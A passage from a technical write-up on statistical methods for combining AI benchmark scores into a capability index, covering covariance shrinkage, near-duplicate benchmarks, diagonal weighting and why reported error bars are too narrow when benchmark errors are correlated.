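The size of the first component doesn't reliably show that something is wrong. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the same threshold and a formula for the component's sample variance, which overstates its true variance. With ten benchmarks, 20 models, an error variance of 1 and $s = 1$, the first component should have a sample variance of 3.0, compared with 2.9 if there were no common capability.

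These formulas describe a limit in which the numbers of models and benchmarks both grow while their ratio stays fixed, so they are only a guide for ten benchmarks and 20 models. Nadler shows that finite samples have no exact threshold, but as the noise grows, the first component can suddenly become unrelated to the true loadings. This happens when the largest accidental pattern in the errors becomes stronger than the real one. The zeros in the table are also slightly too low, because even a random set of ten loadings has an average squared cosine of 0.1 with the true ones.

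In a wide sample of models, $s$ is usually well above the threshold of 1. For ten equally good benchmarks with independent errors, $s = 1$ corresponds to a correlation of 0.09 between scores on different benchmarks. A correlation of 0.68, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in different categories, corresponds to an $s$ of about 21. Correlated errors would lower $s$ but probably leave it well above 1.

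### Range restriction at the frontier

The problem arises when an analyst looks only at the best models, as someone comparing the leading labs would, because there are fewer of them and they differ less in capability.

In the 2025 index, Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 capability units of each other, on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. That spread equals a little over four months of progress. For comparison, Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 were 1.25 units apart. If models were evenly spread over both ranges, the variance of capability in the top ten would be about 1/39 of the variance between Claude 2.0 and GPT-5.

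Epoch AI's scores for 53 models released from January to July 2026 allow a rough estimate of $s$. The scores have a variance of about 30, and their 90% intervals imply an average error variance of about 2. Subtracting the error variance leaves about 28 for real differences in capability, so $s$ is about 14. The ten highest scores span six points, from 156.5 to 162.5, while the interval for each of these models is typically about five points wide. The same calculation for these ten models gives an $s$ of about 0.7. Both estimates depend on error bars that ignore correlations between benchmarks, and the second also depends on ten models selected for their high scores.

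With ten models and ten benchmarks, an $s$ of 0.7 is below the threshold of 1, so the scores would contain almost no information about the loadings. Correlated errors add to the problem because a narrower skill can replace capability as the largest common pattern. In the earlier example of ten benchmarks, five of which shared a skill, the first component overstated the loadings on those five by about 15% relative to the others. If the variance of capability falls to 1/39 of its former value, the same calculation gives loadings on those five about eleven times as large as the rest. An analyst who called this component "capability" would mostly be measuring the narrower skill, however many models were available.

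Selecting models by their index score also lowers the correlations between benchmarks, for the same reason that removing the first component made the average correlation negative in Krakauer's data.

An analyst could estimate everything from the wider group instead. With 53 models and an $s$ of 14, the estimated loadings for ten benchmarks should be very good, with a squared cosine of about 0.99. But the large spread of capability makes weights from the inverse score covariance very inaccurate. Even with complete scores and exact loadings, they give an expected error variance for a new model of about 4.2 times the best attainable, compared with 1.2 times for a diagonal fit with $G = 1.2$. Full weighting would need about 685 degrees of freedom to match the diagonal fit. Among the ten frontier models it would need only about 87, but ten models provide just nine degrees of freedom, too few for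 the inverse to exist.

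## Shrinkage and assumed structure as a middle way

An analyst with too few models to fit a full covariance matrix can still account for correlations. Several methods keep part of the estimated matrix and replace the rest with an assumption. The calculations below use normally distributed errors that the analyst can observe directly, except where they include variation in capability.

### Linear shrinkage

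The simplest compromise is a weighted average of the estimated covariance matrix $S$ and a simpler matrix $T$, called the target:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)S + \alpha T$$

The intensity $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 (it is unrelated to the benchmark slopes $\alpha_b$). If the target is the diagonal of $S$, shrinkage leaves the error variances unchanged and multiplies every covariance by $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the full-covariance fit, and setting it to 1 gives the diagonal fit. For the precise and noisy benchmarks with errors correlated at 0.6, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.3. That lowers the variance of the capability estimate from 1.18 under the diagonal fit to 1.07, about halfway to the best value of 0.98.

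The choice of target matters because a high $\alpha$ reintroduces the target's assumptions. The best-known version, from Ledoit and Wolf's *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2004), uses a target with equal variances and no covariances. For the precise and noisy benchmarks, full shrinkage to that target would give equal weights and a variance of 1.85, much worse than the diagonal fit. An analyst who uses this target should first rescale the benchmarks to have equal error variances. *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026) lists the diagonal of $S$ among the standard alternatives.

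Another target gives every pair of variables the same correlation, the average in the data. Ledoit and Wolf (2003) used it for stocks in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, but warned that it would not suit a mixture of stocks and bonds. It does not suit a mixture of maths and computer-use benchmarks for the same reason. Ledoit and Wolf (2022), in *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking*, suggest a target for two classes of assets, with one variance and one covariance within each class and a single covariance between the classes. This target has five parameters however many variables there are.

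### How to choose the intensity

Ledoit and Wolf choose the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected sum of squared errors in the entries of the covariance matrix. For a diagonal target this works out as

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_{a\neq b}\text{Var}(S_{ab})}{\sum_{a\neq b}E[S_{ab}^2]}$$

The denominator is the expected sum of the squared covariances in the estimated matrix, and the numerator is the part of that sum due to estimation noise. If noise accounts for half of it, $\alpha$ is 0.5. The analyst has to estimate both sums from the data.

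When all error variances are equal, the formula becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{1+m}{1+m+\nu m}$$

where $m$ is the average squared correlation between errors on different benchmarks. With one fitted intercept per benchmark, $\nu$ is the number of models minus one.

| Errors | 10 models | 30 models | 150 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs correlated at 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| All pairs correlated at 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
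| Five of six benchmarks correlated at 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The shrinkage intensity rises when fewer models have been tested, because each covariance estimate is noisier. It falls when the true correlations are strong, because the target is then further from the true covariances.

In simulations with 20 variables and 40 observations, Ledoit and Wolf found that shrinkage to their equal-variance target cut the average squared error of the covariance matrix from 0.537 to 0.272. Shrinkage also fixes some of the problems caused by missing scores. The earlier pairwise correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.2 implied a negative variance, but shrinking them with any $\alpha$ above about 0.19 produces a valid matrix.

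### The wrong kind of accuracy

An accurate covariance matrix does not guarantee an accurate capability estimate. Suppose ten equally good benchmarks all have errors correlated at 0.34. Equal weights are then best, so shrinking all the way to equal variances and zero covariances would not harm the capability estimate. But with 30 models the formula gives an $\alpha$ of only 0.25, because removing the real correlations would make the covariance matrix less accurate. Three-quarters of the noise in the covariances therefore stays in the matrix used to compute the weights. To a first approximation, this leaves about half of the full-covariance fit's excess error.

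Ledoit and Wolf chose their criterion because earlier ones involved the inverse of the covariance matrix and broke down when there were at least as many variables as observations. Their method still helped with a task that depends on weights, building portfolios from 100 stocks. They estimated the covariances from 60 months of returns and made forecasts by adding noise to the actual returns. Shrinkage reduced the volatility of the returns relative to a market index from 2.93 percentage points a year with the unshrunk matrix to 2.06. This result doesn't show whether shrinkage would have beaten a diagonal matrix.

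Error bars are also harder to correct after shrinkage. For an ordinary estimated covariance matrix, theory gives the factor by which the reported variance is too small. *A comparison of shrinkage estimators of the cosmological precision matrix* (2024) notes that there is no general formula for the distribution of a shrunk matrix, so it does not apply such a correction to the matrix's inverse.

### Shrinking each eigenvalue separately

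Linear shrinkage to the equal-variance target moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards their average. Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, introduced a method that gives each eigenvalue its own adjustment:

$$\hat\Sigma = \sum_i d_i\,u_iu_i'$$

Here $u_i$ is the $i$th eigenvector of $S$, which represents a combination of benchmarks. The ideal $d_i$ is $u_i'\Sigma u_i$, the true variance of that combination. In the earlier example of ten independent benchmarks, the estimated eigenvalues ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2, but every ideal $d_i$ is exactly 1. The analyst doesn't know $\Sigma$, so the method estimates the $d_i$ from the overall pattern of the eigenvalues.

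This method is better suited to finding good weights. Ledoit and Wolf report that, in large samples, the same formula minimizes the true variance of the combination with the smallest estimated variance. But that result covers a generic constraint on the weights, and capability loadings are not generic. They are usually all positive, so they tend to align with any skill that raises scores on most benchmarks.

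The method also requires a lot of data, because it has to estimate a whole curve of adjustments. As a rule of thumb, Ledoit and Wolf recommend it when there are more than 50 variables and more than 50 observations. The Epoch Capabilities Index has only 41 benchmarks, and few of them have 50 tested models in common.

Karamikabir and Arashi (2026), in *Restricted Nonlinear Shrinkage of High-Dimensional Residual Covariance Matrices in Multivariate Regressions*, made two changes to adapt nonlinear shrinkage to regression residuals. The first uses known restrictions on the regression coefficients to gain residual degrees of freedom. For example, an analyst with 30 models might fit an intercept, release date and log compute for each benchmark, leaving 27 degrees of freedom. Knowing that compute has no effect on any benchmark beyond that of release date would raise this only to 28. The second change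 reduces the influence of outliers by using the direction of each observation's residuals and ignoring their overall size.

Their designed experiment had 300 observations of 80 variables. The table gives the error in the estimated covariance matrix, measured relative to the true one, so mistakes about low-variance combinations of variables count heavily. The heavy-tailed errors follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces many outliers.

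| Estimate | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unshrunk residual covariance | 27.7 | 109.8 |
| Linear shrinkage | 34.3 | 54.8 |
| Nonlinear shrinkage | 21.0 | 90.7 |
| Nonlinear, resistant to outliers | 21.6 | 22.5 |
| The same, with restrictions | 21.5 | 22.2 |

Resistance to outliers made a large difference, but the restrictions made almost no difference. With normally distributed errors, linear shrinkage did worse than no shrinkage. This can happen because the shrinkage intensity is chosen to minimise a different measure of error from the one used in the comparison.

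Another of their simulation results is harder to believe. The true covariance matrix was the identity, so linear shrinkage towards it should have been nearly perfect, yet they report an error only 22% below that of the unshrunk matrix. The simulations also offer little guidance for a table of 30 models, because they all used at least 200 observations and the outlier-resistant step requires more degrees of freedom than variables.

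### Assuming that most errors are unrelated

As its estimate of the inverse of $\Sigma$, the graphical lasso chooses the matrix $\Omega$ that maximises

$$\log\det\Omega - \text{tr}(S\Omega) - \kappa\sum_{a\neq b}|\Omega_{ab}|$$

The first two terms measure how well $\Omega$ fits the data, and the last penalises its off-diagonal entries, setting many of them to zero. A zero means the errors on two benchmarks are unrelated once the errors on all the others are known. If the penalty $\kappa$ is at least as large as the biggest covariance in $S$, every off-diagonal entry is zero and the result is the diagonal fit.

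The method works well if most entries of the true inverse covariance matrix are zero, as in the simulations by Tan and colleagues, where it kept much of the gain. A group of near-duplicates doesn't fit this assumption. If five errors have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the correlation between any two is only 0.24 after controlling for the other three. The graphical lasso therefore has to detect ten modest partial correlations, and with few models it may keep some and drop others by chance.

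An analyst can instead set small entries of the covariance matrix itself to zero. In their 2011 paper on factor models, Fan and colleagues keep a covariance only if its size relative to its estimated noise exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold moves the result from the full-covariance fit to the diagonal fit. They prove that the resulting matrix is invertible in large samples, even with more variables than observations, if each error is correlated with few others. Their simulations used 500 observations, however, and in small samples removing an entry can make the matrix invalid. For example, three benchmarks can have error correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, but if a threshold removes the 0.3, some combination of the three errors has a negative variance.

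### A few narrower skills

If errors move together because of a few skills, the analyst can build that into the matrix. With one extra skill,

$$\Sigma = D + \gamma\gamma'$$

where $D$ is diagonal and $\gamma$ is the column of the skill's effects on the benchmarks, with the skill's variance set to 1. For 38 benchmarks, this matrix has 76 parameters instead of 741. A second skill raises the number to 113.

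The scores alone can't separate an unrestricted skill from capability, so the analyst has to restrict the skill, for instance by specifying in advance which benchmarks it affects. If that list is wrong, the fit may count some of the skill as capability.

### Priors on correlations

A Bayesian analyst can use a prior that makes strong correlations less plausible. A common choice, the LKJ prior, gives a correlation matrix $R$ a probability density proportional to $\det(R)^{\eta-1}$. At $\eta = 1$ all valid correlation matrices are equally likely, and larger values of $\eta$ favour matrices closer to the identity matrix.

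Even the setting $\eta = 1$ is less neutral than it looks. Under this prior, a single correlation has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\eta+p-1}}$$

Under a uniform prior over correlation matrices, each correlation has a standard deviation of 0.58 for two benchmarks but only 0.16 for 38, because large matrices with many strong correlations are rarely valid. With little data, the prior therefore pulls the estimated correlations towards zero, and the pull gets stronger as benchmarks are added. The prior also treats all pairs alike, so MMLU and MMLU-Pro start out no more correlated than MMLU and a coding test.

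A hierarchical model can include such knowledge through a term $u_{mg}$ for model $m$'s extra skill on benchmark group $g$. If this term has variance $\sigma_u^2$ and the remaining error has variance $\sigma_e^2$, errors within the group have a correlation of $\sigma_u^2/(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2)$. A prior on $\sigma_u^2$ therefore becomes a prior on that one correlation.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software developed at the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models to AI evaluation results, pooling information across questions, subdomains and domains. They recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But those data points are task results, and estimating $\sigma_u^2$ requires many AI models.

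Evidence from a related problem also suggests caution. Aguilar and Bürkner (2025), in *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression*, tested priors that correlate regression coefficients. These priors improved the estimated coefficients when predictors were strongly correlated, but predictions improved only modestly. Aguilar and Bürkner advise against using such priors by default.

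### Near-duplicate benchmarks

Sometimes the analyst knows enough about the benchmarks to avoid estimating any correlations. Suppose six benchmarks each have a loading of 1 and an error variance of 1. The errors on five of them have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and the error on the sixth is independent of the others.

The average of the five has an error variance of (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 0.92, hardly better than one of them alone. If the analyst gives that average a weight of $W$ and the sixth benchmark the rest, the capability estimate has a variance of

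$$0.92\,W^2 + (1-W)^2$$

A diagonal fit weights all six benchmarks equally, so the five correlated benchmarks get a total weight $W$ of 5/6, and the variance is 0.667. GLS with the true correlations lowers $W$ to 0.52 and the variance to 0.479. Averaging the five, then averaging the result with the sixth, gives a variance of 0.480.

Knowing the groups thus gives almost all of the gain. When the errors can be observed directly, a full-covariance fit needs 19 degrees of freedom to beat equal weights in this example, but nearly 2,900 to beat the two-stage average. When the fit must be estimated from scores and the signal ratio is 14, its variance is 0.73 even with 150 models, which is worse than equal weights.

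Grouping the benchmarks incorrectly reduces the benefit. The variance of the two-stage average rises to 0.581 if the analyst pairs one of the five near-duplicates with the sixth benchmark, and to 0.525 if the analyst treats that near-duplicate as a third group. Both variances are still lower than with equal weights.

Grouping benchmarks whose errors aren't strongly correlated is more dangerous. The next table uses the same groups but varies the true correlation among the five benchmarks. The "assumed 0.5" column uses GLS weights for a fixed correlation of 0.5, which are 0.125 for each of the five and 0.375 for the sixth.

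| True correlation among the five | Equal weights | Two-stage average | Assumed 0.5 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.219 | 0.167 |
| 0.34 | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.321 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.406 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.479 |

The two-stage average beats equal weights only if the correlation is above 0.375. The rough guess from Epoch AI's data for benchmarks in the same category was 0.34, so in a table like this one, averaging by broad category would make the capability estimate slightly worse, although averaging near-duplicates would make it much better. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 is a good compromise when the analyst knows the groups but not how closely related the benchmarks within each group are.

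A version of this idea used in finance estimates more parameters. *Block-diagonal idiosyncratic covariance estimation in high-dimensional factor models for financial time series* (2024) divides stocks into clusters, sets the error covariances between clusters to zero and applies a separate Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage intensity within each cluster.

### What 10, 30 and 150 models can support

The following guide assumes that the models are independent and have scores on all the benchmarks. Models from the same lab count for less, and any method that learns weights from the scores needs more models when their capabilities vary widely.

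| Method | 10 models | 30 models | 150 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging known near-duplicates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One correlation per known group | Assume a value | Estimate it | Estimate it |
| Linear shrinkage | No | With few benchmarks and strong, unequal correlations | Yes |
| Graphical lasso or thresholding | No | Only if strong correlations are likely | Yes |
| Skill affecting unspecified benchmarks | No | No | If other restrictions separate it from capability |
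| Nonlinear shrinkage | No | No | With more than 50 benchmarks |

A single correlation per group can be estimated usefully from relatively few models because it pools many pairs of benchmarks. For example, if the true correlation among five benchmarks is 0.34, an estimate from 30 models has a standard error of about 0.09 when it uses all ten pairs, compared with 0.16 when it uses one. With ten models, the pooled standard error is also about 0.16, and an assumed value may do as well as the estimate.

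### Comparing methods on held-out labs

An analyst can test these methods on models left out of the fit. *Cross-validated covariance estimators for high-dimensional minimum-variance portfolios* (2019) chooses the shrinkage intensity this way, trying different values on held-out data instead of using Ledoit and Wolf's formula.

Capability is unobserved, so the analyst can't calculate the errors in the held-out estimates. But if the loadings are right and the weights $w$ satisfy $\lambda'w = 1$, the variance of the estimates across held-out models is

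$$\tau^2 + w'\Sigma w$$

The variance of capability, $\tau^2$, is the same for every method, so the method with the smallest expected variance has the smallest error variance. Predicting hidden scores is a less suitable test, because a method can predict one near-duplicate from another very well without improving the capability estimate.

The variance test fails if the loadings are wrong, since a method can then reduce the variance by cancelling capability. In the earlier two-benchmark example with wrongly assumed loadings, the bad weights give estimates with a variance of 7.25, compared with 8.6 for a plain average, so the test would select the much worse method.

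The test also needs many models. In the near-duplicate example, two-stage averaging lowers the error variance by 0.187 compared with equal weights. If capability has a variance of 1, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.21 with 30 held-out models and 0.09 with 150. Subtracting the capability predicted from release date helps here too.

The analyst should leave out one whole lab at a time and repeat every step of the fit on the remaining labs, including any choice of groups or shrinkage intensity. A random split would put models from the same lab on both sides, so a pattern peculiar to Claude models could appear to hold for new models in general. Luettgau and colleagues compare statistical models with information criteria such as WAIC, which approximates leaving out one data point at a time and so has the same problem when models are related. With four labs, leaving out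 one at a time gives only four results, which is too few to choose among many methods. The analyst should therefore pick two or three candidates beforehand and keep the simplest unless another does clearly better across the labs.

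## The diagonal two-step fit and its error bars

A diagonal two-step fit weights each benchmark by how well it measures capability, without estimating any correlations. It needs only an intercept, a loading and an error variance for each benchmark, so 38 benchmarks require 114 benchmark parameters. METR, the evaluator behind the Time Horizons benchmark, also fits trends in two stages.

### The procedure

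1. Rescale each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1, then convert the rescaled score $q$ to its log odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This turns the S-curve into a straight line.
2. Fit one common capability with independent errors to a wide group of models. This gives each benchmark's intercept $a_b$, loading $\lambda_b$ and error variance $\sigma_b^2$.
3. Hold those numbers fixed and compute each model's capability from whatever scores it has:

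$$\hat\theta_m = \frac{\sum_b \lambda_b\,(y_{mb}-a_b)/\sigma_b^2}{\sum_b \lambda_b^2/\sigma_b^2}$$

4. Regress the estimated capabilities on release date, or on any other predictor, to get a trend.

The log odds become extreme near 0% and 100%, so the first step needs a cutoff. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, but then keeps all of that model's scores. An analyst using log odds might instead drop each score for which a provisional fit puts the model's expected score outside that range. If the cutoff were applied to observed scores, chance would affect which ones were kept. Within the range, a constant error variance is tolerable, because under Epoch AI's noise formula the standard deviation of the log odds is only about 1.7 times as large at 90% as at 50%.

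The second step uses a wide group of models because loadings are hard to estimate from frontier models alone. The third step requires no imputation or matrix inverse.

For example, take benchmarks A and B again, with intercepts of 30 and 20, loadings of 10 and 5, and error variances of 20 and 5. (These are plain scores, not log odds.) Add a benchmark C with an intercept of 10, a loading of 8 and an error variance of 16. A model that scores 47, 33 and 26 has readings of 1.7, 2.6 and 2.0. The precision of a reading is $\lambda_b^2/\sigma_b^2$, which is 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. The capability estimate is (5 × 1.7 + 5 × 2.6 + 4 × 2.0)/14, or 2.11. If the errors are independent, its standard error is √(1/14), or 0.27. Without a score on C, the same model would get 2.15 ± 0.32.

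### What ignoring the correlations costs

If $w_b$ is a reading's share of the total precision and $u_b$ is the reading's error, then

$$\hat\theta_m - \theta_m = \sum_b w_b u_b$$

Each benchmark's error averages zero across models, so the weighted sum of the errors does too, even when the errors are correlated. The correlations change only how widely the estimates scatter. The estimates are therefore unbiased across models in general, but they can still be consistently too high for the models of a lab that trains hard for software, if the table is full of coding benchmarks.

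The argument requires correct loadings, and a fit with independent errors can get them wrong. In the earlier example, a skill shared by five of ten benchmarks raised their estimated loadings by about 15% relative to the rest. If every model has all ten scores, this only changes the scale of the capability estimates. If scores are missing, the estimates also depend on which benchmarks each model has scores for. A model 10 points above average would be estimated at 8.7 points above average if it had scores only on those five benchmarks, and at 10 if it had scores only on the other five.

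When the loadings are correct, the diagonal fit loses only the efficiency gain $G$. The size of $G$ depends on how much the benchmarks differ in quality, where a benchmark's quality is its loading divided by its error standard deviation. The table is for ten benchmarks whose errors all have a pairwise correlation of 0.3.

| Spread of quality (standard deviation divided by mean) | G |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
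| 0.2 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 |

A $G$ of 1.56 is a substantial loss, but recovering it would require learning the correlations from scores. In a wide group of models with a signal ratio of 14, that would take about 253 degrees of freedom.

### When the error variances are noisy too

An error variance estimated from ten models isn't very reliable either. With normally distributed errors its relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/\nu}$, which is 50% when $\nu = 8$ (ten models minus an intercept and a loading). The earlier approximation for what this costs is too optimistic for such small samples. For a large number of benchmarks with independent errors and visible capabilities, using estimated variances multiplies the variance of the capability estimate by

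$$\frac{\nu-2}{\nu-4}$$

The increase is 50% with ten models and 8% with thirty. Equal weights on the readings avoid this increase, but they do better overall only if the benchmarks are similar enough. If the error variances of the readings follow a lognormal distribution, equal weights do better with ten models when the error standard deviations typically differ from their median by less than about 37%, and with thirty models when they differ by less than about 15%.

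Benchmarks probably differ more than that. Epoch AI's prior for the noise levels has a typical spread of 0.5 on a log scale, or a factor of about 1.65. The prior is an assumption made before seeing the data, and it leaves out differences in slope, but it suggests that equal weights are a fallback for very small samples.

Pooling is usually better than either extreme. The analyst averages each benchmark's estimated variance $\hat\sigma_b^2$ with a common value $\bar\sigma^2$, as if the common value came from $d$ extra observations:

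$$\tilde\sigma_b^2 = \frac{d\,\bar\sigma^2+\nu\,\hat\sigma_b^2}{d+\nu}$$

For variances as spread out as Epoch AI's prior implies, $d$ should be about 3. In a table where the common variance is 20, a benchmark with an estimated variance of 5 would then have an adjusted variance of about 9 with ten models and 6.5 with thirty. The Bayesian index makes a similar adjustment automatically because it estimates the middle and spread of the noise levels together with its other parameters.

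### The forecast combination puzzle

Economic forecasters have argued about the same choice since 1969, when Bates and Granger proposed combining forecasts of one quantity with weights based on their past errors. Each forecast corresponds to a benchmark, and each past period to a model. The best weights come from the GLS formula with every loading equal to 1.

Bates and Granger suspected that correlations between forecast errors would be too poorly estimated to be useful, and suggested weighting each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) describes larger studies by Newbold and Granger in 1974 and by Winkler and Makridakis in 1983 that supported this suspicion. They found that combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that used them. An even simpler method, a plain average of simple forecasts, came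 third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition. Studies from 1992 found that forbidding negative weights was enough to make regression-based combinations at least as accurate as the plain average.

Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle, because the elaborate weights should do better in large samples. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to estimation error in the weights, and their simulations support leaving out the error covariances. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, adds that competing forecasts often have similar error variances, so the bias from equal weights can add less forecast error than estimating better weights would.

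The size of these findings warrants some caution. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests of forecast accuracy can hardly distinguish two combinations of the same forecasts, because the noise from the underlying forecasting models is much larger than the effect of the weights. So a study that finds no significant difference between simple and optimal weights is only weak evidence that they are equally good.

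The mathematics applies to benchmarks almost unchanged, but the data differ. Benchmark analysts never see the errors, as forecasters eventually do, which strengthens the case for ignoring correlations between benchmarks. However, all forecasts of next year's inflation miss the same unforeseeable events. No choice of weights removes that shared error, and its size makes the gain from good weights look small. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also mentions the argument that when every forecast is weak, the best weights are close to equal. Benchmarks vary much more in quality than forecasts do, so forecasters' success with diagonal weights is more relevant here than their success with plain averages.

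### Weighting in other fields

Altonji and Segal (1994), in *Small Sample Bias in GMM Estimation of Covariance Structures*, used simulations to measure the bias that estimated weights introduce. They simulated ten sample variances, all estimates of one population variance of 1, and combined them using either equal weights or weights from the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. Equal weights were optimal because the ten estimates were independent and equally precise. With estimated weights and 50 observations per variance, the combined estimate was on average 7% too low for normal data and 20% too low for data from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails.

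In other tests, the optimal weights had a real advantage. When five of the variances came from normal data and five from the heavy-tailed distribution, the optimal weights would have made the estimate 1.56 times as efficient as equal weights. The estimated weights made it only 1.12 times as efficient, and the answer was 13% too low.

The downward bias arises because an unusual observation raises both a sample variance and its apparent noise, so estimates that are too high get too little weight. Benchmark weights learned from other models shouldn't cause this bias, because those models' errors are unrelated to the errors of the model being scored. The bias can still arise if the analyst calculates a score's weight from the score itself. On the log-odds scale, a lucky result above 50% looks noisier than it should and gets less weight, so it is safer to base the weight on the expected score.

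The loss of precision carries over more directly. Altonji and Segal removed the bias by computing the weights from one half of the data and applying them to the other. For the heavy-tailed data, the typical error was still 0.202, compared with 0.125 for equal weights, so the variance was 2.6 times as large. The earlier formula for normally distributed errors, $(\nu-1)/(\nu-p)$, gives a ratio of only about 1.6 for samples of that size. If benchmark errors have heavy tails, the break-even numbers of models in earlier sections are probably too low.

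Their most striking result used real data on the earnings and working hours of 1,536 American men. They treated these men as the whole population, drew samples of 500 from them, and estimated 39 parameters from 210 variances and covariances. Full weighting gave estimates of about 0.15 to 0.3 for most of the parameters they examined, when the true values were all 1. Its typical error was usually two to seven times that of equal weighting. Using only the diagonal of the covariance matrix reduced the bias substantially, but they didn't publish those figures.

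Psychologists compare full and diagonal weights when they fit factor models to questionnaires. Full weighted least squares weights the correlations between questions by the inverse of their estimated covariance matrix. With 20 questions there are 190 correlations, so that matrix has 18,145 distinct entries. In 2004, Flora and Curran simulated questionnaires of 5 to 20 questions and found that a diagonal method, which takes its weights from the variances alone, had smaller biases and a more reliable test of fit. Their result supports using diagonal weights in the second step, in which the analyst estimates loadings. But it exaggerates the danger of full weights in the third step, because an error covariance matrix for 20 benchmarks has only 210 distinct entries.

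In two-group classification, the diagonal method is called the "independence rule", or naive Bayes. A typical application is diagnosing a type of leukaemia from the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved that when variables far outnumber cases, the worst-case error rate of the full-covariance rule approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The independence rule keeps a better guarantee if $K$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the error correlation matrix, stays bounded.

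Their argument gives a useful limit for benchmarks as well. The inequality they use implies that, with known loadings and error variances,

$$G \le \frac{(1+K)^2}{4K}$$

For ten benchmarks with all errors correlated at 0.3, $K$ is 5.3 and $G$ can't exceed 1.87, however unequal the benchmarks are. In the leukaemia data $K$ was roughly 30, so $G$ could be as high as 8, yet the independence rule did much better than the full-covariance rule.

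The guarantee has a gap when every pair of variables has the same positive correlation, which may well be true of benchmark errors. $K$ then grows with the number of variables, and Bickel and Levina show that the worst case for the independence rule is also no better than guessing. But that worst case requires loadings that differ a lot, probably in sign. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) points out that the independence rule loses nothing when the signal is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix. Benchmarks with equal quality and equal correlations satisfy that condition exactly.

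Leaving out correlations doesn't protect against every kind of estimation error. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) describes how the independence rule, which ignores correlations, can do no better than guessing when it must estimate the effects of many weak variables. An analyst who adds dozens of barely informative benchmarks, each with its own estimated loading, faces a milder version of that risk.

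The method most similar to the whole procedure comes from macroeconomics. In *A Two-Step Estimator for Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, Doz, Giannone and Reichlin extract a few common factors, such as the state of the business cycle, from a large panel of economic series. They first estimate the model's parameters using principal components and ordinary least squares. Then, holding these fixed, they estimate the factors with a Kalman smoother, which weights each series by its own error variance and also uses neighbouring months. They prove that the estimated factors converge to the true ones as the panel grows. A companion 2006 European Central Bank paper covers maximum likelihood and finds that wrongly ignoring correlations between the series' errors has a negligible effect on the factors when there are many series and many periods.

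These theorems assume that errors are correlated weakly enough to cancel when many series are averaged. A table of 10 or 40 benchmarks has few series by that standard. And if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the errors never fully cancel, however many benchmarks are added.

### Ten benchmarks that count as fewer than three

The main objection to the diagonal fit concerns its error bars. Suppose $p$ equally good benchmarks have errors with a common correlation $\rho$. Their average is only as precise as the average of

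$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{p}{1+(p-1)\rho}$$

independent benchmarks. For ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.3 this is 2.7. The diagonal formula assumes ten, so its standard error is too small by a factor of √(10/2.7), or 1.9.

| Benchmarks | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Standard error too small by | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Standard error too small by | True coverage of a "90%" interval, ρ = 0.3 |
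|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 61% |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 47% |
| 40 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 36% |

The effective number of benchmarks cannot exceed $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.3 even a large table is equivalent to at most about 3.3 independent benchmarks. The reported standard error still shrinks as more benchmarks are added.

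Even these figures assume that the analyst has the right error variances. When capability is unobserved, the fit counts an error shared by all benchmarks as capability. With ten benchmarks and an error correlation of 0.3, its error variances would therefore be 30% too low, and the standard error would be too small by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.9.

Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If GPT-5's benchmark results had overstated its capability by one point, a model that belonged at 170 would come out at about 168. An unrecognised correlation among GPT-5's benchmark errors would therefore make the intervals of all newer models too narrow.

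### Estimating the covariance without inverting it

The trouble with estimated correlations comes from the inverse, and error bars don't need one. If the weights $w$ are fixed, the variance of a weighted sum of errors is $w'\Sigma w$, and the analyst can estimate it by putting the estimated matrix in place of the true one. For normally distributed errors, the relative standard error of $w'\hat\Sigma w$ is

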